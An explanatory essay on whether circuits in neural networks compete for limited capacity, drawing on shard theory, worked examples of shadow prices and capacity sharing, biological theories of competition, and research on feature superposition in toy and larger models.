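# Do circuits in a neural network compete for limited capacity?

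## Circuits, training and the claim that circuits compete

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or some text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the function's many internal numbers step by step until its outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model uses the same set of numbers to translate, add, write code and recall facts. Researchers have found parts of such networks that do recognisable jobs, and they call these parts circuits. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, say that circuits compete, meaning that training strengthens some at the expense of others because the network has limited capacity. Whether they are right depends on what "capacity" means and whether a trained network ever runs out of it.

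### A network of three neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. In many networks that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. Activations vary with the input, while the parameters change only in training.

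Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in a middle layer, and one output neuron that skips the ReLU. All biases are zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- a = 0.5·h₁ + 1·h₂

For the input (2, 1) the middle activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 2.5. For the input (1, 2) they are 3 and 0, and the output is 1.5.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The LibreTexts chapter *Learning with gradient descent* uses half the squared distance between the desired output y and the actual output a, averaged over the n training examples: C = (1/2n) Σ‖y − a‖². If the right answer for (2, 1) is 3, the output is off by 0.5, and the loss on that example is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

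The gradient, ∇C, is the list of rates at which the loss C changes as each parameter increases. A step of gradient descent moves every parameter slightly against its slope, w → w − η∇C, where η is the learning rate. A small change Δw in the parameters changes the loss by about ∇C·Δw. For a small gradient descent step, Δw = −η∇C, so the loss changes by about −η‖∇C‖². This is never positive, so the loss falls or stays the same.

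If the middle layer in the example is fixed and only the two output weights are trained, the slope for each weight is minus the error times the activation that feeds it, which gives −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. With η = 0.01, the weights become 0.515 and 1.005, the output rises from 2.5 to 2.55, and the loss drops from 0.125 to about 0.101. The more active neuron's weight gets the larger correction. But both corrections depend on the same error, so once the output reaches 3, both weights stop changing, regardless of which contributed more to the increase. On the input (1, 2), the neuron h₂ outputs zero, so the slopes for all its weights are zero and a training step doesn't change them.

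Real networks differ mainly in size. The one in the LibreTexts chapter recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixel values and learns from 60,000 images. The loss sums over all the images, so its slope for any one weight is a sum of 60,000 terms, one for each image. Some of these terms push the weight up and others push it down, but the weight can take only one value for all the images.

### Features and circuits

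The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. This space has two dimensions in the example above and thousands in a large language model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in this space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed features in this sense as the basic units of neural networks. Sometimes the direction lies along a single neuron. InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in that paper, has neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. As the image rotates, one of these neurons gradually stops firing while its neighbour in the family starts. A comment in *What is a circuit?* points out that early papers used "feature" both for the property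 of the input and for the network's internal representation of it, which some researchers now call a "latent".

A circuit is a group of neurons and weights in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues describe it as a subgraph consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

One of the few fully mapped circuits comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to trace.

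This circuit closes quotation marks in Python, where a string can open with a single or double quote but must close with the same kind. In the first layer, one neuron activates on either kind of quote, marking its position. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single quotes, recording the type. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

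The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 edges (nonzero weights). To test circuits of this kind, the team froze every other node at its average activation, and the model still did the task. When they removed the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the circuit is a real part of the model rather than an artefact of the analysis. But it is still connected to the rest of the network. Its four main components have 41 edges in all, and 32 of those play no role in closing these strings. Circuits are even harder to separate in ordinary dense models, where most weights are nonzero. The smallest circuits that Gao and colleagues could extract from a dense model of similar ability were about 16 times as large.

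### Shard theory

A prominent version of the view that circuits compete comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They began with human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes their view that these values are influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. They call these influences shards. For example, a friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

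The same account is meant to cover AI systems that learn by reinforcement, where a network acts, receives a reward signal, and is updated to make rewarded behaviour more likely. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, explains the mechanism with the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue. The reward system cannot identify which computation led to the reward, so it reinforces whatever was active in roughly the last half minute. Those computations gain what Udell calls "staying power" and activate more readily when similar inputs return. Simple computations chain together into larger ones. On this view, shards in a neural network are subcircuits, which may share feature-detecting neurons or have their own.

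Several shards can be active at once, and the theory describes them as bidding. For example, when a child sees a juice pouch, the child's juice-shard raises the probability of plans that lead to juice. It is unclear how literally to take the bidding. One commenter on a post about the theory thought that reflex-like shards bid for outputs directly, while others bid for control of a small planning module. Udell stresses that shards can affect things only through a few channels, mainly the body's movements. Shards therefore both coordinate and engage in zero-sum conflict, where one shard's gain is another's loss.

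In that post, *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023), Beren Millidge asked "What would it even mean for 'shards' to compete". Millidge's best guess is that shards are fairly independent subnetworks, each implementing some behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the present situation resembles those in which it earned reward. In this account, the subnetworks "compete" because their outputs pass through a normalising function such as the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to one.

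Millidge did not assume that networks consist of separate circuits. A network might instead be one large circuit that each reward updates as a whole, in which case there would be no separate circuits to compete. The evidence in early 2023 was mixed. In InceptionV1, higher-layer features depend on many lower-layer features, which suggests a single circuit, but researchers had isolated several fairly self-contained circuits in transformers. Millidge knew of almost no internal studies of large networks trained by reinforcement, which are the networks shard theory is about. The quote-closing circuit has since strengthened the case for separable parts, though only in models whose training forces the parts to separate.

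### Influence over an output and room in the network

The softmax makes circuits compete within a single pass through the network. Suppose one circuit gives "go left" a score of 2 and another gives "go right" a score of 1. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields 73% for left and 27% for right. If training lifts the first score to 3, the split becomes 88% to 12%. The "go right" circuit now has less influence over this choice, but its weights haven't changed, and it still works as well as before when the other circuit is inactive.

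Competition for lasting capacity would be different. It would take place over thousands of training steps and determine which circuits keep weights and dimensions of their own. A circuit that lost would be weaker, noisier or absent on every input, including inputs where no competing circuit was active.

Either kind of competition can occur without the other. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for heads that face right. Olah and colleagues found that the two inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast, so they compete on any one image. Yet both persist in the weights, and later neurons respond to either. Conversely, a circuit that closes Python strings and one that helps to rhyme French verse would rarely be active on the same text, so they have no output to compete over, but they could still need the same neurons.

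Shard theory's mechanism does not establish that circuits compete for limited capacity. That a reinforced circuit fires more readily does not mean another circuit must shrink. The claim needs a further premise, that capacity used by one circuit is unavailable to the others. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues) explicitly adopts this premise as a hypothesis about small networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). It suggests that an untrained network already contains many possible solutions, which compete under resource constraints until the "fittest" prevail. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill and colleagues, 2023) also uses the word "competition", for a case in which the weights of a few neurons grow fast while those of the others slowly decay. Competition for capacity would produce this pattern, but so would training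 that merely shrank every weight that wasn't useful.

A circuit that wins control of an output can cause lasting change in the network, because an agent's behaviour affects what it experiences next, and so what training reinforces. Udell's example is a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. In the theory's terms, the student's other shards, while they are still stronger, steer the student away from situations that would strengthen the egotistical one. This effect works through the choice of experience and would occur in the same way in a brain or a network with unlimited space, so it is not evidence that circuits compete for space.

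Circuits need not divide a network's capacity into separate shares, because they can use the same weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. If two circuits both use a weight at its current value, neither prevents the other from using it. They conflict only when the best value for one circuit differs from the best value for the other.

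### Two opposed intuitions

Intuitively, a finite network has to divide limited resources. A layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand dimensions, and each weight can hold only one value. InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature over neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and interpret it as a way to save neurons for more important tasks, which would make little sense unless neurons were scarce. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) extends this idea from features to circuits, treating superposition as a way to fit in as many circuits as possible. Gao and colleagues also found that when a model's total size was held fixed, every cut in the number of nonzero weights made it less capable.

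The opposite intuition is that large networks commonly have more parameters than they need to fit their training data (they are overparameterised), so a new circuit can form in weights that nothing else depends on. The model can close a string using 12 nodes, with all its other nodes frozen, which leaves nearly the whole network free for other work. If most circuits are that small, many can form before they interfere with each other, and when one fades during training, the cause is probably not a lack of capacity.

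## What makes a shared resource scarce and contested

Both intuitions accept that a network is finite, but a finite resource isn't necessarily scarce. On a quiet morning, a library reading room with 200 seats might hold 30 readers. Each occupies a seat that nobody else can use, but no one goes without. In exam season, readers fill the same 200 seats, and a newcomer has to wait until somebody leaves.

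The room also has a single wall clock. One reader looking at it doesn't stop another from doing the same, so the readers don't compete for it even when every seat is full.

A resource is contested if it meets three conditions at once:

- It is finite.
- The limit binds, which means that its users would do better with more of it.
- One user's share reduces what the others can have.

The seats meet all three conditions during exam season. On the quiet morning, the limit on seats has no effect, and the clock never meets the condition about shares. Biologists define competition in much the same way. According to Macmillan's *Limited resources foster competition*, a textbook section, competition means that one party's use of a resource leaves less of it available to another, and it can arise when there are fewer resources than individuals seeking them. Sea anemones, for example, compete for space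 in rocky shallows.

Whether a limit binds is harder to observe than the other two conditions, because a resource can be fully occupied without being scarce. Thirty readers can fill a room by putting their coats and bags on the neighbouring chairs, but a reader loses almost nothing by moving a bag to let someone sit down. Similarly, every neuron in a network could be active on some input because the circuits are spread over more neurons than they need. The useful measure of scarcity is therefore how much better the network would perform with one more neuron, or how much worse with one fewer, since a count of active neurons can't show that neurons are scarce.

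### The price of one more unit

This measurement is called the shadow price in constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best outcome within a limit. For a neural network, the shadow price of a resource is how much the training loss would fall if the network had one more unit of it.

Suppose two circuits divide R units of some resource. The first receives r₁ units and has a loss of 4/r₁ on its task. The second receives r₂ units and has a loss of 1/r₂. The best split minimises the total loss, 4/r₁ + 1/r₂, subject to r₁ + r₂ = R.

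With R = 3, an even split gives losses of 2.67 and 0.67, or 3.33 in total. A little more of the resource would reduce the first circuit's loss at a rate of 4/r₁² = 1.78 per unit, but the second's at only 1/r₂² = 0.44, so moving a small amount from the second circuit to the first lowers the total. Moving more keeps lowering it until the two rates are equal, which happens when r₁ is twice r₂. The best split is therefore 2 and 1, with losses of 2 and 1 and a total of 3. Both rates are then 1, and this common rate is the shadow price, the rate at which a small addition to R would reduce the total loss whichever circuit received it.

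For any R, the best split is 2R/3 and R/3. The total loss is then 9/R, and it falls at a rate of 9/R² per unit of added capacity. With R = 30, the circuits receive 20 and 10 units, the loss is 0.3, and the rate is 0.01. The rate applies to small additions, so a full extra unit lowers the loss by somewhat less. For example, the rate at 3 units is 1, but going from 3 units to 4 lowers the loss by 0.75.

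With ten times as much of the resource, one more unit reduces the loss by only a hundredth as much as before. But the limit still constrains both circuits, because each would do better with more. With losses of this shape, scarcity matters less as the resource grows but never ends.

How much the limit matters also depends on whether improvement is measured in proportional or absolute terms. One per cent more of the resource lowers the total loss by about one per cent whether R is 3 or 30. A developer who cares about proportional improvements would call the resource equally scarce in both cases, while one who cares about the absolute loss would hardly notice the limit in the larger network. Researchers estimate how much extra capacity would lower a real model's loss by using scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's loss to its size.

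The marginal value of capacity, meaning the rate at which total loss falls as capacity is added, can also be zero. Suppose the first circuit needs 4 units to do its task perfectly, the second needs 2, and below those amounts each circuit's loss is the square of its shortfall. With a total capacity of R = 4, the best split is 3 and 1, which leaves each circuit 1 unit short with a loss of 1, and the marginal value is 2. It drops to 1 at R = 5 and to zero at R = 6, where both losses reach zero. Beyond that the network has slack, meaning capacity that it does not need. With R = 10, the first circuit could hold anything from 4 to 8 units and leave the rest to the second, and the total loss would still be zero.

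A real task follows one or the other of the two patterns depending on whether a finite mechanism can complete it. The circuit that closes Python strings needs only 12 nodes, so more nodes would probably add little. Recalling facts about the world is closer to the first pattern, because there is nearly always a rarer fact left to store.

These prices assume that the network divides its resource optimally, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Suppose that R = 10 in the second example and training has given 9 units to the first circuit and 1 to the second. The first circuit then has 5 units it doesn't need, while the second is short by 1. The network has enough for both, but someone who saw only the second circuit's error might conclude that it was full. A larger network might still reduce that error if training happened to give the second circuit more, so improvement with size is weaker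 evidence of scarcity than the formula suggests.

### Shares, losses and harm

"Zero-sum competition" between circuits could mean three different things, which the examples distinguish. It could mean that the circuits' shares of a resource add up to a fixed total. It could mean that their losses add up to a fixed total, so that any improvement in one circuit makes another worse by an equal amount. Or it could mean only that each circuit does worse because the other is there.

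| Case | Best shares | Losses | Loss of each circuit if it had all R units | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses 4/r₁ and 1/r₂, R = 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 1 |
| The same losses, R = 30 | 20 and 10 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.13 and 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Needs of 4 and 2 units, R = 4 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| The same needs, R = 10 | 6 and 4, among others | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

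The shares in every row add up to R, so they are zero-sum, but the total loss can change. When R = 3 and the split moves from even to 2 and 1, the first circuit's loss falls by 0.67 and the second's rises by 0.33, so the total loss falls. If R grows from 3 to 30, both losses fall.

The losses do behave almost as if they were zero-sum in one case. At the best split of a binding limit, the two rates are equal, so a small transfer helps one circuit about as much as it hurts the other. Someone who made small changes to a well-trained network could find this trade-off everywhere without learning how large those rates are, since they are equal at both R = 3 and R = 30.

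Harm is a circuit's loss when it shares the R units with its neighbour minus its loss when it has all R units to itself. Each circuit's harm is 0.67 in the first row and only 0.07 in the second. The last row is the clearest case of sharing without harm. The shares still add up to ten, so one circuit can hold more only if the other holds less, but the harm to each is zero.

Harm can also occur without any shortage. A reader who talks loudly in a nearly empty reading room still disturbs the others. In a network, one circuit's activity can disturb another's output even while other neurons are unused. Such interference shows that the two circuits overlap, but we need further evidence to show that a lack of capacity forced them to overlap.

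### Parts that serve two circuits

So far every unit has belonged to one circuit or the other. Suppose instead that, with the losses 4/r₁ and 1/r₂ and with R = 3, one unit can serve both circuits in full, as a neuron that detects quotation marks might serve several tasks that involve quoted text. The circuits don't compete for this unit, but they still divide the other 2. Since the shared unit counts toward both r₁ and r₂, these now add up to 4, and the losses fall from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.75. Adding a fourth unit, with none shared, would reduce the losses by the same amount.

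A shared part may also be easier to learn. If training on either of two tasks moves a weight in the same direction, training on one speeds up learning of the other. A circuit for a rare task could benefit from a part the network had already learned for a common task, and deleting the common task's circuit would then worsen performance on the rare task.

If a shared weight w would ideally be 1 for one circuit and 3 for the other, with losses of (w − 1)² and (w − 3)², the best compromise is 2, which leaves each circuit with a loss of 1. A second weight would let each circuit have its own and remove the total loss of 2. The lack of a second weight therefore causes the conflict, even though neither circuit has displaced the other. In a network with spare weights, training could in principle separate the two uses.

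### Reproductive competition in biology

Philosophers of biology have also had to distinguish having a smaller share from being harmed, because natural selection looks like a contest for a limited total. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) treats being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree and describes it with five parameters, each ranging from zero to one. One parameter, α, measures competitive interaction with respect to reproduction, which is how far one individual's reproductive success reduces the prospects of others. The other four concern the fidelity of heredity, the supply of variation, whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness, and how far differences in reproductive success depend on the individuals' own characteristics.

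In a review symposium under the same title, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) examined these parameters. David Queller explained α as replaceability, meaning that if one lineage could never displace another, the two don't belong to the same population. Kim Sterelny thought α was a useful first attempt but too simple, because competition is often local. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours, and they with theirs, but it has a negligible effect on a tree a kilometre away. A single value of α for the whole forest doesn't capture this structure. The same would probably be true of a neural network, where two circuits might need the same neurons in one layer while a third operates in a different layer.

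The nearest equivalent of α for circuits is the harm in the table, which is large when R = 3 and zero when there is slack. A circuit's share of the total is a different quantity, and in a well-known case from biology, shares change while α is zero. Lewontin (1970) argued in *The Units of Selection* that natural selection does not require competition for a scarce resource. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use but divide at different speeds, selection still occurs.

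Suppose two strains start with 1,000 cells each, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After two hours, the faster strain has 64,000 cells and the slower has 16,000. The slower strain's share has dropped from 50% to 20%, but it has as many cells as it would have had alone.

The simplest model of selection makes the same point in general terms. In the replicator dynamics, which *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter in a later textbook by Godfrey-Smith, presents, type A has a share p of the population, and each individual leaves on average W_A offspring if it is of type A and W_B if it is of type B. The share of A in the next generation is

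p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

Multiplying both W_A and W_B by the same number leaves p′ unchanged. If A leaves twice as many offspring as B, A's share follows the same path whether B's numbers are growing, holding steady or shrinking. We therefore cannot tell from shares alone whether one type's success is limiting the other's growth.

Scarcity affects whether each type in a population grows or shrinks in absolute numbers. When rabbits spread through colonial Australia, the fittest multiplied fastest, but many less fit rabbits multiplied too. *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes how such a population eventually reaches a point where one type can increase only if another decreases. From then on, a type whose share falls also falls in number. Darwin made this struggle for existence central to his theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that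 Lewontin's conditions for selection do not mention it.

Some biologists use the word "competition" more broadly. Mallet holds that competition and natural selection are identical, because both depend entirely on differences in growth per head. By this definition, circuits would compete whenever training strengthened them at different rates. That could happen in a network of any size, so it would not show whether capacity is scarce. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition (α) is a core attribute of populations that undergo paradigmatic selection, though not the only important one. A high α for circuits would therefore not be enough to show that they undergo such selection.

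These distinctions limit what we can conclude from a change in the relative strength of circuits. As in the softmax example, a circuit can lose influence over an output without becoming weaker. Even if its weights have shrunk, the cause may be weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights.

Deleting the stronger of two circuits and training further is a better test, but it both frees neurons and restores the error that the stronger circuit had been correcting. The weaker circuit may then grow simply because it has that error to correct. Adding unused neurons while leaving the stronger circuit in place separates the two effects. If the weaker circuit improves by using the new neurons, capacity was scarce. If it does not change even though training can reach those neurons, something other than a lack of capacity was limiting it.

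## How features share the dimensions of a layer

Features appear to compete for the dimensions of a layer. A layer with 1,000 neurons has at most 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other. If it stores one feature along each, later layers can read any feature without picking up the others. Any further feature has to overlap with at least one of these, but the network can still store it if it can work despite some overlap. Superposition is the use of overlapping directions to represent more recoverable features than a layer has dimensions. It causes interference between features, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active.

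The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives two reasons why features that share dimensions can interfere only slightly with each other. A space with many dimensions contains a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and features are sparse, so only a few are active on any one input. The post also says that a neuron that responds to several unrelated features does not prove superposition, because features at right angles produce such neurons whenever their directions don't line up with the neurons.

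### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, in which a layer with one dimension has to carry two features. The layer's activation is a single number h. The features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The layer stores them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

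The readout is correct unless both features are present. If only the first is present, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1. If neither is present, both estimates are 0. If both are present, they cancel, so h is 0 and both estimates are incorrectly 0.

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Both are present with probability p², and the squared error is then 1 for each feature, so the expected total error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reporting the second as absent gives an error of 1 whenever the second is present, or p on average. Sharing therefore has the lower expected error when p is below one half. When p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with one feature dropped.

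A layer can also store both features in the same direction, so that each readout is the average of the two. The readouts are correct when both features or neither are present, and each is off by a half when only one is present. The expected error is therefore p(1 − p), which is lower than 2p² when p is greater than one third. Shi and colleagues report a calculation in which Tom McGrath found this arrangement in a closely related model, for features that are common and important.

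Storing features in opposite directions works only because the readout is nonlinear. Without the ReLU, the best readout of h recovers half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. The number of features that fit in a layer therefore depends on how the next layer can read them.

With a second dimension, the network could store both features perfectly, so having only one adds 2p² to its loss. This increase is 0.005 at p = 0.05 and only 0.0002 at p = 0.01, although two features share a single dimension in both cases.

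### Three features in a plane

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For directions of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they coincide, 0 at right angles, −½ at 120 degrees and −1 if they are opposite.

When one feature is active with strength t, the three readouts before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output is exact. When two features are active with strength 1, each reads as ½, because each subtracts ½ from the other's readout. A more elaborate decoder could correct this. But when all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer's activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from the one where no feature is active.

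The directions here are as far apart as the plane allows, so the failure comes from which features are active together. In the general theory, too, the width a layer needs depends strongly on how many features are active at once. Let d be the number of features a layer might have to represent and k the largest number active at once. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, a well-chosen encoding with a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly with k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width that grows only with k·log(d/k). In both cases, d enters only through its logarithm, so a layer can represent a very large number of features if few of them are active on any one input. These results concern storing features, and computing new features from overlapping ones requires a wider layer.

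### Dividing up the width

Two papers from 2022 introduced a measure of how much of a layer each feature takes up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called it the feature's dimensionality, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, called it the feature's capacity. Let wᵢ be the direction that stores feature i, with a length |wᵢ| that reflects how strongly the layer represents the feature. The feature's capacity share is

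Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the inner product and the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a share of 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and each of three features at 120 degrees has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A feature that the layer drops has a share of 0.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, the share also equals the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout. This is why the readout without a ReLU recovered only half the variance of each feature in the opposite pair.

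The shares add up to at most m, the width of the layer. To prove this, let F be the matrix Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, so that the denominator of Cᵢ is wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, where F is inverted on the space that the directions span. Summing the right-hand side over all features gives the dimension of that space, which is at most m. The opposite pair reaches this bound with ½ + ½ = 1, and the three features in a plane reach it with 3 × ⅔ = 2.

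In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues used the matrix F to study toy models in which the features' shares add up to the layer's full width. The features in these models fall into groups at right angles to each other, and a feature interferes only with others in its own group, so the competition is local.

Reaching the bound is not evidence of scarcity, since 1,000 features along 1,000 directions at right angles also reach it, without any interference.

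Another bound limits how little the directions can overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs add up to at least

d(d − m)/m.

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Directions arranged as a regular pentagon reach this minimum. Each has a squared overlap of about 0.10 with each of its two neighbours and 0.65 with each of the other two, for a total of 1.5 per feature. Adding a sixth feature would raise the minimum to 12, and giving the original five a third dimension would lower it to 3.3.

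This bound limits how the feature directions can be arranged, but its effect on the error depends on the readout. If the five features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, a linear readout along their own directions has a total squared error of 7.5. Shi and colleagues show that optimising the linear readout while keeping the directions fixed reduces the error to d − m, or 3. When features are sparse and nonnegative, a ReLU can remove much of the interference that a linear readout leaves.

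### What training produces in small models

The formulas give limits on what a layer can store but don't predict which arrangement of features training will produce. Elhage and colleagues studied this by training small networks to pass a list of n features through m dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They gave each feature an importance weight that multiplied its error in the loss.

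In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, each feature got its own dimension, shared dimensions with others, or was dropped during training. One experiment passed 20 features through five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the five most important each got a dimension and the other 15 were dropped. As the researchers made the features sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs, and sharing gradually spread to the most important ones.

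With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at ¾ (tetrahedra), ⅔ (triangles), ½ (opposite pairs), ⅖ (pentagons) and ⅜ (square antiprisms). In a later replication, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that features began to share dimensions when the fraction of inputs they were active on fell to a little under 60%, and formed arrangements denser than opposite pairs below about 25%.

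One of the 2022 experiments directly shows features competing for space. Five features, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one of them was active more often, training moved the other four away from it. When it was active less often, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the fifth, which by then gave a lower loss than keeping all five. Elhage and colleagues thought that this geometry was probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model, and they were very unsure what would carry over to real networks.

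Scherlis and colleagues derived an allocation rule for a similar problem. When the loss is at its lowest, a little more capacity would reduce it at the same rate for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its own rate is still above this common rate when its share is 1, and it gets nothing if its rate is below the common rate even when its share is 0. The same rule divided R units between two circuits in the earlier example. The common rate is the shadow price of a dimension.

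"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" examines when features share dimensions, using a network that has to predict a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. Sharing in this network depends on each feature's kurtosis. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average second power. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. Above 3, each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last, so dividing a dimension between features can reduce the network's error. At 3 or below, returns don't diminish, and each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

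For a feature that is active with probability p, and spread evenly around zero when active, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Suppose a layer has three neurons and six such features, five of them equally important. If p = 0.1, the capacity formulas give the sixth feature a whole dimension once it is about 2.1 times as important as each of the others, and none when it is less than 0.18 times as important. Between those values, it gets part of a dimension. If p = 0.5, the range for sharing shrinks to between 0.85 and 1.16. Small differences in importance then decide whether a common feature is represented at all, whereas a sparse feature can be much less important than the others and still keep part of a dimension.

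These results remain the starting point for the subject, but later work has identified limits to them. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold of 3 applies to independent features in this particular quadratic model, and that the calculation describes the best allocation, which training may not find. They also note that language models represent some concepts on curves or in several dimensions, so counting single directions misses some of what a layer stores.

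Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, scaled up the model of Elhage and colleagues to 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow layers, training still split the features into two groups, one well represented and one almost absent, even though nothing distinguished them in advance. As the width grew, more features became well represented, until all of them were. The critical width at which all features are well represented grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. In this experiment, E·log(n/E) is about 265, which gives the critical width up to a constant factor, so a few hundred dimensions can be enough for 10,000 features.

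In layers much narrower than the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, and it falls only slowly as the layer widens. Well above the critical width, every feature is represented and the loss comes from interference, which grows roughly with E² and falls as 1/m, much like the earlier example in which the total loss was 9/R. How quickly loss falls with size is therefore an unreliable measure of scarcity, since a slow fall can also mean that a layer is far too narrow. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones are more likely to be represented in a narrow layer, and the critical width rises.

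A layer does not have to put all its features into one shared space. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared toy versions of these models with ordinary "dense" networks of the same total size. One set of models had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, which were either kept together in one network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

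In Chaudhari and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, the features' shares of the dimensions still added up to the total width, but the models stored fewer features per dimension, and superposition declined as the number of experts rose. A feature competes for room only with features that the router sends to the same expert. Adding experts also removed the sharp jumps between dropping a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. The dense network had a lower error at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts, so less interference between features doesn't imply better use of the available dimensions. These were toy models with artificial data, and routing in large language models is more complicated.

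### Signs of crowding in larger networks

In a real network, nobody has a list of the features or their directions, so researchers cannot compute the capacity shares directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions out of a large set. They calculated an effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the fraction of total activation that recovered feature i accounts for. (F here is a number, not the matrix above.) A hundred equally active features give F = 100, while one dominant feature among a hundred gives a value close to 1. If F exceeds the number of neurons, they count the layer as in superposition. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the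 true amount of superposition.

They then increased the demands on image classifiers through adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The effective number of features rose in networks with ample capacity for a simple task, which they call "abundance". It fell with harder tasks or smaller networks, which they call "scarcity". This is close to a test for slack, since a network with spare capacity can respond to a new demand by adding features, while a full one has to give some up.

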